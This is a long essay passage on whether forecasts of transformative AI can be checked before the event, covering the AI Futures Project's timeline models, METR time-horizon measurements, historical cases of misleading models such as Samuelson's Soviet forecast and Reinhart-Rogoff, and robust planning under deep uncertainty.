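The new model the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025 comes closer to what dynomight had asked for. It ties time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. In the model, progress slows if companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and researchers, and speeds up if AI takes over research.

Lifland now gives a 90% probability that each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last, up from 45%. This change alone would have made his dates earlier, but other changes outweighed it. For example, the authors raised their estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. If the first doubling took 5.75 months, each later one took 8% less time than the one before, and effective compute grew steadily, the horizon would become infinite after 72 months instead of 45.

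The new model also predicts a different milestone, an Automated Coder, which Lifland considers easier to reach than a superhuman coder. His median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for the easier milestone was 2032 in December, so his timeline had lengthened by more than two years.

He still regards the shape of the curve as one of the model's two biggest limitations, because it is so hard to estimate. The other is that people disagree widely about how capable an AI must be to automate coding. titotal's critique had concentrated on the curve, and Lifland and Jurkovic had disagreed from the beginning about the capability required.

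The authors now give several reasons for having a model. They still consider it good enough to inform decisions, alongside other evidence, and they want to explain their reasoning and give other forecasters something to improve. The use that is easiest to hold them to is working out how far new evidence should change their minds, which they can do because the model produces many possible paths, each with its own predictions for the next year or two.

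They have also separated prediction from advice more clearly than they did in 2025. In their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is partly a recommendation, the American government acts as they hope it would. Lifland said that writing it forced them to work out what rules an international agreement on AI would need. This partly addresses Huang's complaint, though it came more than a year after the forecast.

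The team planned to revise its dates every quarter in 2026. The first revision moved them earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. The authors said they were somewhat more confident because of better modelling and evidence. The first version of the new model had used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The update is subtitled "uplift and revenue", meaning how much AI speeds up its users and how much they pay for it. AI companies can now measure both.

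## What can be checked before the event

If AI companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research, people can test part of a forecast before the event it predicts. Critics who raise the uncheckability objection usually assume the opposite. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model gives people understanding of the world only if the dependencies it shows are real.
2. People can know that the dependencies are real only from evidence that is independent of the modeller's judgement.
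3. Forecasts of transformative AI have no such evidence.

Nobody can therefore tell whether these forecasts give understanding. A forecaster might still understand AI research very well, but readers could not distinguish that forecaster from the ones who were wrong.

### Why the evidence might be missing

In their 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed. An astronomer with no recent asteroid disasters to count can use the laws of motion. Someone who has neither can point to a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction from AI has no similar past events to count and no theory precise enough to calculate from, and that nobody has a relevant forecasting record.

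A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is not much evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events. Suppose 100 events each have a 0.1% chance of happening. Probably none of them will happen, as someone who said 0.1% would expect. But that result would be only weak evidence against someone who said 1%, even though that forecast was ten times too high.

This argument is strongest against the extinction probabilities it was aimed at. A growth model of AI research has a partial reference class in human research, and its conditional conclusions don't need a probability. But there is still no laboratory staffed by AIs in which to check whether φ + λ is above 1.

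In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. A mathematician can verify a sum because it is a closed system, where nothing outside can change the answer. Groundwater is an open system, and a hydrologist who has measured the rock at a few boreholes has to estimate the rest. Even if the model gives the right water level, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model may fit equally well.

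They concluded that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never verify it, and that models are mainly useful for exploring questions and challenging accepted ideas. Epstein could have agreed with much of that. Critics can't easily use the argument against AI forecasts alone, because it applies equally to weather models, which people sensibly rely on. It is more useful to ask how far observations have confirmed a particular model.

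### Where the premises need changing

Schelling's turtles are a counterexample to the first premise if it is meant to cover everything people learn from models. They would have shown that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice even if no real city worked that way. The premise does hold for bigger claims, such as the claim that a shortage of chips will hold back automated research, because someone who believes this understands something about the world only if it is true.

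The second premise is too strict if it excludes all judgement, since even METR's staff have to choose which tasks to give an AI. A better test is whether evidence could have shown the modeller to be wrong. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement fails the test, because no measurement available then could have shown that one year was wrong. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Those estimates pass, because METR's next results could easily have contradicted them.

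People disagree most about the third premise, partly because they use "uncheckable" for three different problems.

| Problem | Example | What people can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever check the claim | "There was a 10% chance of an AI takeover by 2035" | If there is no takeover, nobody learns whether the chance was 10% or 1% |
| Nobody can check it before people must act | "Research will go 25 times as fast once AIs match the best researchers" | The answer, but perhaps too late to use it |
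| Nobody can check it apart from the modeller's guesses | "An Automated Coder needs a one-year time horizon" | Whether the conclusion follows from the guess |

Much of AI 2027's preferred timelines model had the problem in the last row. By titotal's count, the central estimates were about 18 months for the growth of time horizons and another 24.5 months for further obstacles, so the obstacles made up more than half of that part of the forecast. The forecasters had estimated the time for these obstacles directly, and titotal objected that the estimates were guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, "so there's no good way to validate them".

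### The first nuclear chain reaction

An event can be predictable even if it is the first of its kind. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction. It took place under the stands of a sports ground in a large city, so the group needed a good idea beforehand of what would happen.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is above 1, the reaction grows. For each neutron that enters a pile with k below 1, the total number of neutrons over all generations is:

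1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The physicists could therefore tell that they were approaching the threshold. As they stacked up layers of graphite and uranium, they plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when k reached 1, and extended the line. They correctly predicted that they would need about 57 layers. They had also learned how pure the materials had to be by testing smaller piles for more than a year.

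By November 1942, the group had measured the parts of a self-sustaining chain reaction separately and had watched the same process below the threshold. Someone applying the third premise at the time might still have said that there was no evidence about such reactions, because nobody had ever produced one.

The growth equation for AI research also has a threshold, at φ + λ = 1. Fermi's group had already seen small piles behave as their equation predicted, but nobody has shown that AI research follows the growth equation.

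Good tests of the parts can miss a problem that matters only at a larger scale. In September 1944, engineers at Hanford, Washington, started a reactor much more powerful than the Chicago pile. Within about a day it shut itself down, because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The Chicago pile had run too briefly, and at too low a power, to reveal the problem. The engineers could fix it because the builders had left room for extra fuel. A company that puts a million AIs to work on research could run into a similar problem that a trial with a thousand would not have revealed.

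### Running a model backwards

A backcast is probably the cheapest check, because it needs no new data. titotal used one to test the part of AI 2027's timelines model that describes how AI speeds up AI research. With the central values, the original code amounted to this:

speed of progress = ½ × [1 + 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^(p/P)]

Here p is the progress made since the simulation began, and P is the progress needed to reach a superhuman coder. The formula averages two speeds because AI was assumed to speed up work on algorithms but not the growth of computing power. The values 1.1 and 8.5 are how much AI speeds up work on algorithms at the start (p = 0) and when a superhuman coder is reached (p = P).

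For past dates p is negative, so the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed falls towards a half. titotal found that the formula puts the speed in 2022 at about 0.6 of the baseline rate. That can't be right, since research without any help from AI is supposed to run at a speed of 1. It also implies that progress had sped up by more than 60% since 2022, while Jurkovic, one of the two forecasters, thought AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. titotal calculated that the superhuman coder's 8.5 would have to be 1.17 for the formula to give a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 today.

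A forecaster might object that the formula was only meant for the future. titotal answered that nothing is special about 2025, so someone who had started the simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds. This seems right, especially since the forecasters believed that AI had already begun to help.

The formula Lifland had intended for algorithms passes the test:

speed of work on algorithms = 1 + 0.1 × 75^(p/P)

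The modeled research speedup approaches 1 in the past, as it should, but it would also do so if the superhuman coder made research 3 or 30 times as fast. The backcast therefore exposed a mistake in the formula but can't test how much the superhuman coder would speed up research, which matters most for the future.

### Measuring time horizons

Time horizons are the part of these forecasts that people have measured most carefully. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and times the successful attempts. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results, which has this form:

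chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly the AI's success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, a slow decline.

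By 2026 the best AIs could do almost all the tasks used to test them, which made their abilities hard to measure. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has changed its tasks twice. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set, which hardly affected the long-run doubling time for 50% horizons (195.8 days on the old set, 196.5 on the new) (METR 2026). The change in November was bigger. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the tasks with checkable answers, public AIs reached horizons of up to 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities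 are improving rapidly* (2026), by METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including tasks that no human tester had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and the 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to better people, which would bias the doubling time as well.

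Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AIs covered much of that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the speed-up people noticed then may have come from the tasks. That can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly once they were well past 30 minutes.

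Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where each degree is always the same amount of extra heat, so nobody can say whether AI's ability itself is growing exponentially. A forecaster can still predict a horizon and be right or wrong about it. The problem arises when the forecaster treats the horizon as a measure of how close AI is to doing research.

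### Which curves the new results favour

The table shows how many times longer horizons should have become since March 2025 under four assumptions about the doubling time.

| Doubling time | By August 2025 | By December 2025 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months (METR's average since 2019) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Always 4.5 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 22 |
| Always 3.5 months (METR's figure for the period from 2024) | 2.7 | 5.9 | 52 |
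| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time (AI 2027, without AI's help) | 2.2 | 4.3 | 48 |

In March 2025 the best public AI had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 times as long, which fits the faster curves, but its 80% horizon was only 1.7 times as long, which fits the slowest.

One commenter in tdo's thread thought the 80% result was strong evidence against AI 2027, whose graph showed a horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. But the project's model hadn't produced that graph. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that 80% horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the actual model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The same measurements could therefore show that AI 2027 was about 50% too fast, if compared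 with the graph, or almost exactly right, if compared with the model.

In January 2026 titotal remarked that METR's plain exponential had held up better than AI 2027's curve. This was a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it was weak. By December 2025 the first and last rows of the table differ by less than a factor of two, and the error bars on a single AI can be wider than that.

By November 2026 the rows differed much more. If the old and new tasks are comparable, 50% horizons had grown about 27-fold in 20 months, nearly four times as much as a seven-month doubling time implies. titotal was right that a plain exponential could still fit, but it had to grow much faster than METR's long-run average.

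It is harder to tell whether the doublings are getting shorter. AI 2027's doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 2.5 over those 20 months, and its average is 3.6, the same as METR's figure. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would give the same average, so the average alone can't show whether the doubling time is falling. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. These figures look like gradual acceleration, though the tasks changed over the period and the single-year estimates are based on few AIs.

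The evidence against AI 2027's full curve, which includes AI's help with research, is clearer. In February 2026 its authors wrote that a typical run at AI 2027's speed would reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. The longest 50% horizon METR reported in November was 27 hours, which corresponds to about 5 hours at 80% if the ratio is the same as for GPT-5. Even the ten-hour ceiling in one of titotal's six curves isn't yet refuted, because it is also for 80% success, though METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

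### Predictions for the next year

Forecasters can also test a model of a distant event by checking what it implies for the next month or year. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but without very large jumps.

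In January 2026 Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The result for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, felt that her forecasts for software were already much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to her original median, but her forecast was for results on the old tasks, so it is hard to know whether she was right in January or in March.

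AI 2027 made many such predictions, and AI Futures Project, which published it, graded the ones about 2025. For each prediction with a number, the group compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, so something that took four months instead of the predicted two had a pace of 50%. The overall pace was about 65%. The group also judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

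| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a well-known coding test by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| The leading company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they cared more about what AIs could do with it. A simple average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason is a good one, but a reader who weighted every prediction equally would think AI 2027 had done considerably better.

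The size of OpenBrain's lead may matter more than any of the other numbers, because the plot depends on it. In one of the endings, OpenBrain's committee can slow down partly because no American rival is close behind. If several companies are within two months of one another, a vote at one of them has much less effect on the outcome.

The grade was then used to adjust the dates. At 65% of the pace, the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and slower growth in computing power and staff would move them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method keeps every event in the story and changes only when it happens, so even very poor results for 2025 could not have shown that the events of 2027 were wrong.

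AI 2027's predictions for 2026 can be checked against a tracker run by Johannes Haus, an outside consultant who broke the scenario into 66 testable statements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that until a few weeks before the article, Haus put real progress at about 70% of the predicted pace. MIT Technology Review found that the scenario had been largely right about revenue, spending on data centres, power use, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. This fits how the scenario was written, since spending could be projected from a trend but people's reactions had to be imagined.

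### A prediction that failed within three months

The AI Futures Project's newer model failed a test in November 2026. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

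This is some of the best evidence against the third premise. The model predicted something other people could measure, and the result surprised the model's builders. They said so and looked for the reason, but reached no firm conclusion.

They responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up from AI had reached 1.7 by November. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the growth from May to November was then less steep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

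Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right and the world has turned out to be one of its unusual cases. But the paper suggests that the model was wrong. If so, the surviving runs may match November for the wrong reasons, and there is little reason to trust their results for February. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem but assume that a recent trend will continue.

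### Scoring rival forecasters

A forecaster whose predictions are poor may still be better than the alternatives. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in his own published forecasts. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

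These scores are evidence against the claim that unaided judgement or general forecasting skill would serve people better than specialised models. However, the forecasts weren't independent tests, because AI progressed quickly throughout the period and anyone inclined to expect fast progress did well on many questions at once. Scores from a slow period would also be necessary to show which forecasters can predict whether progress will be fast or slow.

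### What happens after a superhuman coder

Almost all of this evidence is about progress up to a superhuman coder. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, that coder arrives in March 2027 and makes AI research 5 times as fast. An AI that matches the best human researchers follows in July and makes it 25 times as fast, and by November a much better one makes it 250 times as fast. Even if the forecasts of time horizons proved exactly right up to 2027, they would not confirm any of these multipliers.

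A reviewer in Inference Magazine expected a superhuman coder to make research between 20% and three times faster, because AI companies are short of computing power for experiments. The reviewer quoted Sholto Douglas, who had worked at Google DeepMind and guessed that its Gemini programme would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times the computing power. A company could test that guess on a small scale today, and the result would help narrow the range for the first multiplier.

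*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any, would mean that AI could automate coding. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's figure. Some requests at a real company may be impossible for anyone to complete, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to read 27 hours as three days of a researcher's job.

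METR's open-ended tasks are closer to what the later multipliers depend on. METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 that extinction probabilities were unreliable, told MIT Technology Review that these more creative evaluations were a welcome change. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

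If METR repeats the open-ended tasks every few months, forecasters will be able to see whether AIs' research judgement is catching up with their coding. If a model predicts those scores in advance, they would have some reason to trust it about the stage when AIs start choosing the experiments. The 250-fold speed-up would still be a guess, because it depends on AIs that are much better than any human researcher, and nobody has such an AI to test.

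## Acting on a model that has not been tested

People have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can measure how far a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research. Epstein thought that people in this position can't avoid using a model and can only choose whether to write it down. When sceptics asked him why anyone should bother with modelling, his favourite answer was "You are a modeler." Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is running a model in their head. They usually haven't checked whether its assumptions are consistent, what follows from them or how they compare with data.

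When people asked Epstein whether he could validate his model, he answered in a similar way, by asking whether they could validate theirs. At least other people could replicate his results, and he could vary the assumptions to find out which ones mattered.

These advantages help anyone who wants to criticise or improve a model, but they don't make the first version accurate. Suppose the couple saving for a flat are both 30. They calculate in their written budget that they will have the deposit in five years, but they have a vague sense that they'll manage it by 40. The vague sense may well be closer, because it draws on what happened to their friends, whose boilers broke and whose hours got cut. The couple left such things out of the budget because they didn't know what number to put in.

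Professional modellers make the same mistake. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a RAND note for the US Army, Bankes (1992) complained that analysts bias their results by modelling in detail whatever they know how to model and ignoring the rest. He thought computer models could give "an illusion of analytic certainty" about problems nobody understood well.

Epstein's retort about validation also proves less than it seems to. If nobody has validated the forecaster's model or the sceptic's hunch, there is reason to distrust both. The sceptic may even have the better model, since "it could be five years or fifty" is also a model in Epstein's sense, and a model that allows for many outcomes can be more accurate than one that allows for few.

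### What an action takes for granted

A model offered for understanding becomes a prediction once somebody acts on it, though often a narrower one than its headline prediction. People who act on a model expect the action to make a difference, so the model has to be right about that difference. If a couple saving for a flat cut their spending, their budget has to be right about how much their savings will rise, but it can be wrong about the date they can buy.

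A company that improves its security because of the theft in AI 2027 doesn't need the year to be right. But a student who leaves university because superhuman coders may arrive in 2027 is relying on the date, so the scenario could be good enough for the company's decision but not for the student's.

The student doesn't need to be certain, of course. Suppose that acting early brings a gain of B if AI arrives soon and a cost of C if it doesn't, and that p is the chance that it arrives soon. Acting is worthwhile if

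p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

If acting on a correct forecast does nine times as much good as acting on a wrong one does harm, a 10% chance that the forecast is correct is enough. If the good and the harm are equal, the chance has to be above 50%. Corrections to AI 2027's simpler timelines model cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. This would have made no difference to someone who needed only 10%. Someone who needed 50% would have acted on the original estimate because of mistakes that the forecasters later fixed.

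### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal ended the critique of AI 2027 with advice. People should look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI, and avoid actions that could blow up in their faces if they turn out to be badly wrong.

One admirer of the critique, who works on AI governance, disagreed with this part, arguing that extreme uncertainty has to include a decent chance that AI transforms the world within our lifetimes. On this view, the many people doing nothing about it don't have a robust plan, and staying in the same job is also a bet. The admirer thought that saving less or putting off having children for a few years was a fair hedge, and that a computer science student who dropped out to work for a safety charity would be fine.

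Inaction is a bet too, but not necessarily a worse one than the alternatives. Some of these hedges are also harder to undo than the admirer acknowledged. For example, people who put off having children for several years sometimes find they can't have them.

The argument about governance is stronger. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or try to win over the current administration. Someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to build up expertise in industry or at a federal agency. A person who splits their effort between the two may achieve little in either case, so even rough evidence about which future is more likely could be very valuable. But because the decision depends so heavily on the odds, a bad model of them can also do a lot of damage. The admirer conceded that overreacting might do more harm than underreacting, because people who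 raise a false alarm lose credibility.

In the comments under the critique, Ben West asked which model titotal considered better. If no model of AI timelines has strong conceptual or empirical support, West didn't see how titotal expected people to make decisions. Another commenter, Arepo, answered that it depends on the decision. AI 2027 might be enough to stop people dismissing fast progress without considering it, but not enough to justify moving a large share of the world's charitable money into preparations for 2027. A third commenter, Jonas Hallgren, pointed out that critics can show that a model is wrong without offering a replacement.

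JWS, who had read a draft of the critique, objected to West's apparent claims that a shoddy model is better than none and that people need a model to make decisions about their lives. JWS argued that people can also rely on common sense, or on whichever explanation of the world seems best to them. West replied that "model" was meant to include all of these, and that intuition is one more model, with no special authority, which might turn out to be better or worse than AI 2027. If the term is that broad, West and JWS hardly disagree, but West's question loses much of its force, because titotal could answer that ordinary judgement is the better model.

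### Two formal models that misled people

JWS gave two examples of formal models that were worse than nothing. The first was Paul Samuelson's forecast, in the best-selling economics textbook of the period, that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half of American output and growing faster. The time to catch up then depends on the gap between the two growth rates:

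years = ln 2 / gap

It takes 23 years with a gap of three percentage points, 35 years with a gap of two, and 139 years with a gap of half a point, and it never happens if there is no gap.

In *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, Levy and Peart (2006) read the overtaking dates off Samuelson's graphs in three editions. Marginal Revolution gives the dates for the 1980 edition.

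| Edition | Earliest overtaking | Latest overtaking | Years after the edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Nineteen years after the first forecast, the earliest overtaking date was only one year closer. Samuelson's explanations included bad weather and a shorter working week. JWS exaggerated in saying that Samuelson had predicted an inevitable overtaking, because the dates from the first three editions are all based on the fastest Soviet growth he considered reasonable, and slower growth would have pushed them back. The "latest" column is therefore misleading too, since his own range of growth rates allowed later dates.

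Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, blame the mistake partly on an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient and partly on a lack of interest in how its institutions worked. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, two left-leaning writers of the time, described the Soviet economy more tentatively and with less reliance on simple theory, and avoided the error. This is good evidence for JWS's claim that an informal account can be better than a formal one. It is weaker evidence of harm, since nobody in this exchange named a decision that the textbook made worse.

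Samuelson's mistake is easy to see today because he drew the graph, as Epstein could point out, but Samuelson and his readers could also have compared the editions in 1970. The forecast stayed in the book for at least another decade. Levy and Peart suspect that economists had a motive to excuse it. Economists had only one model of a planned economy, so its failure would have seemed like a failure of economics itself. Levy and Peart offered this as a hypothesis in 2006, with little evidence beyond the three editions.

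The second example did influence policy. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries grew much more slowly once their public debt passed 90% of GDP. Their published figures for average growth were 2.8% a year for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% for those above 90%. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) repeated the calculation for 20 countries from 1946 to 2009 and corrected the figure for countries above 90% to 2.2%.

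The spreadsheet error that people remember, as JWS did, was only one of three problems. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out several years of data. New Zealand had debt above 90% from 1946 to 1949, and in those years its economy grew by 7.7% and 11.9%, shrank by 9.9%, then grew by 10.8%. The calculation left out all four years but included the same years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of them.

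The third problem was that Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, however long it had spent above 90%. Suppose one country spends a single year there and shrinks by 8%, while another spends 19 years there and grows by 2% a year. Averaging the two countries gives −3%, but averaging the 20 years gives 1.5%.

By the time the three critics published their results, Paul Ryan's budget plan had passed the US House of Representatives with this paper as its only evidence that high debt slows growth. George Osborne, the British chancellor, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's senior economic official, had often cited the paper. Its effect on policy is harder to judge, since politicians who wanted to cut spending might have done so anyway.

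Osborne needed to know what would happen to growth if Britain reduced its debt. Even a correct average would not have shown him this, because a recession can raise debt and debt can also cause a recession. Herndon and colleagues point out that the 2010 papers assumed that debt was the cause.

The case also shows that outsiders may need to see a model's calculations as well as its data before they can correct it. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but the critics couldn't reproduce the results until they received the working spreadsheet in April 2013, three years after publication. The AI 2027 forecasters published their code from the start, and titotal's critique appeared within three months.

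### Many models, and what to do with them

Levy and Peart propose competition between models as the remedy for Samuelson's mistake. Gregory Lewis, replying to West, suggested much the same for AI. He argued that people who want to base important decisions on toy models should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027 very little weight.

Taking a weighted average of several models reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. Suppose AI 2027 gets a tenth of the weight, and the other models give an average chance of 5% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The combined chance is 10% with AI 2027's original figure of 55% and 7.5% with the corrected 30%, so a correction of 25 percentage points changes the result by only 2.5 points. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and ten models that all extend METR's time horizons will be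 wrong in the same way if time horizons are a bad guide.

Bankes had proposed a different way of using many models. He imagined the American military building the ultimate combat simulation, with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Its graphics impress everyone and its managers get promoted, but then critics find unrealistic results, and every revision takes a long time to check for new bugs. Eventually the project collapses, and work starts on its successor. Bankes thought the builders' mistake was trying to predict something unpredictable.

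He wanted analysts in this situation to build many small models, each designed for a particular question, and to treat every run as an experiment that gives information about the model. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes this from the more familiar practice of putting what researchers know into a single model and using it to predict. An analyst who explores in this way looks for an argument for one policy over another that holds up across the plausible models, rather than averaging their results, even if nobody knows which of them is right.

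This idea grew into a field called decision making under deep uncertainty, which JWS recommended as an alternative to toy forecasts. Uncertainty is deep when people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes argues that methods that need agreed probabilities are of limited use under deep uncertainty.

### Two plans and three futures

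Suppose a foundation has £10 million for AI safety. It can spend everything in the next two years, or spend half and keep half in reserve. The table gives invented scores for how much good each plan does in each of three possible futures. A plan's regret in a given future is the better plan's score minus its own.

| Plan | AI transforms the world in 3 years | In 12 years | In 30 years | Worst score | Largest regret |
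|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Keep half in reserve | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Keeping a reserve is the robust plan. It never turns out as badly as spending everything could, and the foundation would regret it less in the worst case. But if AI arrives in three years, the foundation will wish it had spent everything.

A real analysis would vary many more things, such as what other funders do, how much early research helps and how the reserve is invested. The analyst might run the model 10,000 times, mark every run in which the reserve plan scores below 40, and look for what those runs have in common. Perhaps the plan fails mostly when AI arrives within four years and the trustees take a year to release the money. The foundation can then improve the plan by letting its staff release the reserve at short notice, without deciding how likely early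 arrival is, and run the model again to see where the new plan fails.

But the scores still come from a model. If early research does no good, the 100 in the table is wrong, and so is everything the foundation worked out from it. Bankes accepted that analysts can't examine every plausible model and must establish from outside the models whether an insight applies to the real problem. A planner who uses robust planning doesn't need a date but still needs evidence about what each action would do.

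Choosing a robust plan still depends partly on probabilities. Lifland agreed with titotal that most people shouldn't do things that would go badly wrong if AI takes a long time. But he thought it hard to follow the advice about robust plans "without having at least a vague idea" of how likely the various futures are, and he noted that titotal hadn't given a probability of AGI by 2030.

The foundation's table supports his argument. If the trustees add a fourth future, in which AI arrives in three years and a stock market crash wipes out the reserve, spending everything still scores 100 but the reserve plan scores 50, so the plan's largest regret rises from 30 to 50. Spending everything is then the safer choice by that measure. To decide whether to include such a crash, the trustees therefore have to judge how probable it is.

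They may not need a very exact one. Let p be the chance that AI arrives in three years. Spending everything beats the reserve plan by 30 points in that future and loses by 40 in both of the others, so its average advantage is:

30p − 40(1 − p) = 70p − 40

This is positive only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Trustees who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 45% can still agree to keep the reserve.

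### Whether the odds should be a single number

Trustees who think the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80% have a harder problem, because which plan is better depends on where in that range the chance falls. Anthony DiGiovanni and Ryan Greenblatt argued about this kind of case in the comments on titotal's critique.

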